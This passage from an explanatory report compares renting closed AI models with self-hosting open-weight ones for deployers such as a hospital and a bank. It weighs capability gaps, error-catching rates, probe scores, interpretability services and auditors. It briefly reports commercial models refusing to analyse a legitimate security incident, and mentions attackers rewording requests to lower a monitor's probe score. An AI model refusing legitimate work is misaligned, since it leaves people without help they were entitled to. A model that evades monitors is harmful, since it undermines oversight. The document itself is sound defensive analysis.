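The gap also depends on the subject. An analysis from May found that it had averaged four months since January 2026 on a general index from the research group Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, found in October that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.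 The cybersecurity gap matters more to a bank that wants a model to analyse intrusions than to a hospital that uses one to simplify letters.

These figures are for the best open-weight models, which many deployers can't afford to run. A hospital with only two H100 processors would have to choose a much smaller model and could be well over three months behind.

On routine work, a large gap in benchmark scores may make little difference. Dheeraj Pandey, whose company DevRev makes customer-support software, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models achieve "almost the same accuracy and precision on enterprise tasks". He was citing DevRev's own benchmark, so the hospital should compare both kinds of model on its own letters before relying on his claim.

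### Is a weaker model easier to oversee if it can be inspected?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A simple calculation shows how much better the hospital's checks would have to be with a weaker model. With invented figures, suppose that a rented model writes a wrong dose in 2 of every 1,000 letters and a weaker self-hosted one does so in 10. If the pharmacist catches 80% of the errors in either case, the numbers that reach patients are

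rented: 2 × 0.20 = 0.4

self-hosted: 10 × 0.20 = 2

To match the rented model, the hospital would have to catch 96% of the weaker model's errors. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, white-box tools didn't help explain natural errors, so access to activations is unlikely to make up that difference. If the weaker model made only three errors per 1,000 letters, the hospital would need to catch about 87% of them, and reading the raw traces might be enough.

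Weaker models have some advantages for oversight. Pachocki and colleagues found that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, so a weaker model's trace may leave out less of its reasoning. The hospital could also have a stronger model check a weaker one's work. And a model that can't carry out a complicated cyberattack is less dangerous if somebody misuses it.

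But weaker models aren't necessarily more cautious. The Next Web reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, but that it refused none of the hazardous requests in the test. Reviewers of a strong model's output may also stop reading carefully if they almost never find a mistake. The hospital could guard against this by occasionally adding a letter with a deliberate error to the pharmacist's sample and removing it afterwards.

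The weaker model is therefore most attractive for work that both models can do well. The bank might reasonably accept a few more errors in return for being able to rerun old decisions. The hospital would take a bigger risk, because a patient may act on a letter long before anyone investigates it.

### Arrangements between renting and self-hosting

A deployer can get some of the benefits of self-hosting without running its main model.

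| Arrangement | Does it exist? | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Managed hosting | Yes | Full traces if the host passes them on, and a downloadable copy for tests |
| Hosted interpretability service | Goodfire launched one in 2024, but had deprecated its API by February 2026 | Access to a model's internal concepts without running the model |
| Provider that returns probe scores | A proposal | A signal from the activations of a closed model |
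| Provider that returns fuller traces | Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then stopped | The model's own account of its reasoning |
| Hosted model with a self-hosted one in reserve | Yes, any deployer can set it up | The provider's monitoring, and a fallback if the service fails or refuses |
| Outside auditors with deeper access | The EU's regulator can appoint them for some systems; audits on behalf of deployers are a proposal | Expert inspection of a model that the deployer can't inspect |

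Managed hosting is probably the best compromise for a hospital that wants raw traces. Cooley notes that hosts may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls, although the customer must then manage another supplier that handles its data. The hospital should ask for proof of the model version and precision that the host serves.

A hosted interpretability service goes further and gives customers access to a model's internals through an API. Goodfire launched one, Ember, in December 2024 for two Llama models. Customers could see which concepts were active, strengthen or weaken them, and build classifiers from them. In one demonstration, Ember detected signs of a jailbreak and strengthened the model's tendency to refuse. In another, a classifier that used just three concepts judged the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. This classifier was a quick experiment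 and isn't good enough for a bank to rely on. Goodfire later withdrew the API, so a customer that had built its monitoring on it would have needed a replacement.

No provider is known to offer customers general access to probe scores, although Anthropic has built probes for its models and Google runs them in Gemini. Sending a score would cost almost nothing. The main danger is that an attacker could reword a request until the score fell. A provider could reduce this risk by sending scores only to verified customers, in a daily log. It could also train a probe on letters that the hospital had labelled, which would let the hospital choose what to detect. The alert systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 come closest, but the providers decide what those systems detect.

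Combining a hosted model with a self-hosted one is easier to arrange. Gillin reports that companies already match models to tasks. The bank could rent a model for its staff chatbot and host another for loan decisions. The hospital could host a small model for days when its provider is down or has suspended the hospital's account. Hugging Face needed such a fallback when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its servers.

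A reserve model helps only if somebody keeps it ready. It needs its own instructions, filters and alert thresholds, because the hosted model's settings may not suit it. The hospital could run the reserve one morning a month, with a pharmacist checking every letter. That would show whether the smaller model is still good enough after changes to the letters or the software.

Outside auditors could inspect a closed model for a deployer that can't access its weights. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and can appoint independent auditors. Cooley explains that the Office's exclusive authority covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, so it would not extend to an assistant that the hospital built on somebody else's model. The auditors also work for the Office, which must publish its decisions on breaches and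 binding commitments, but a hospital may never hear about a weakness that doesn't lead to such a decision.

A group of hospitals could instead pay an auditor to check whether a provider's model invents doses, using the model's activations and unedited traces, and to report to all of them. The provider would have to agree, and the report would soon be out of date if the provider kept changing the model. A self-hosting hospital can give an auditor the weights without asking a provider, if the licence allows it, and can keep using the audited version.
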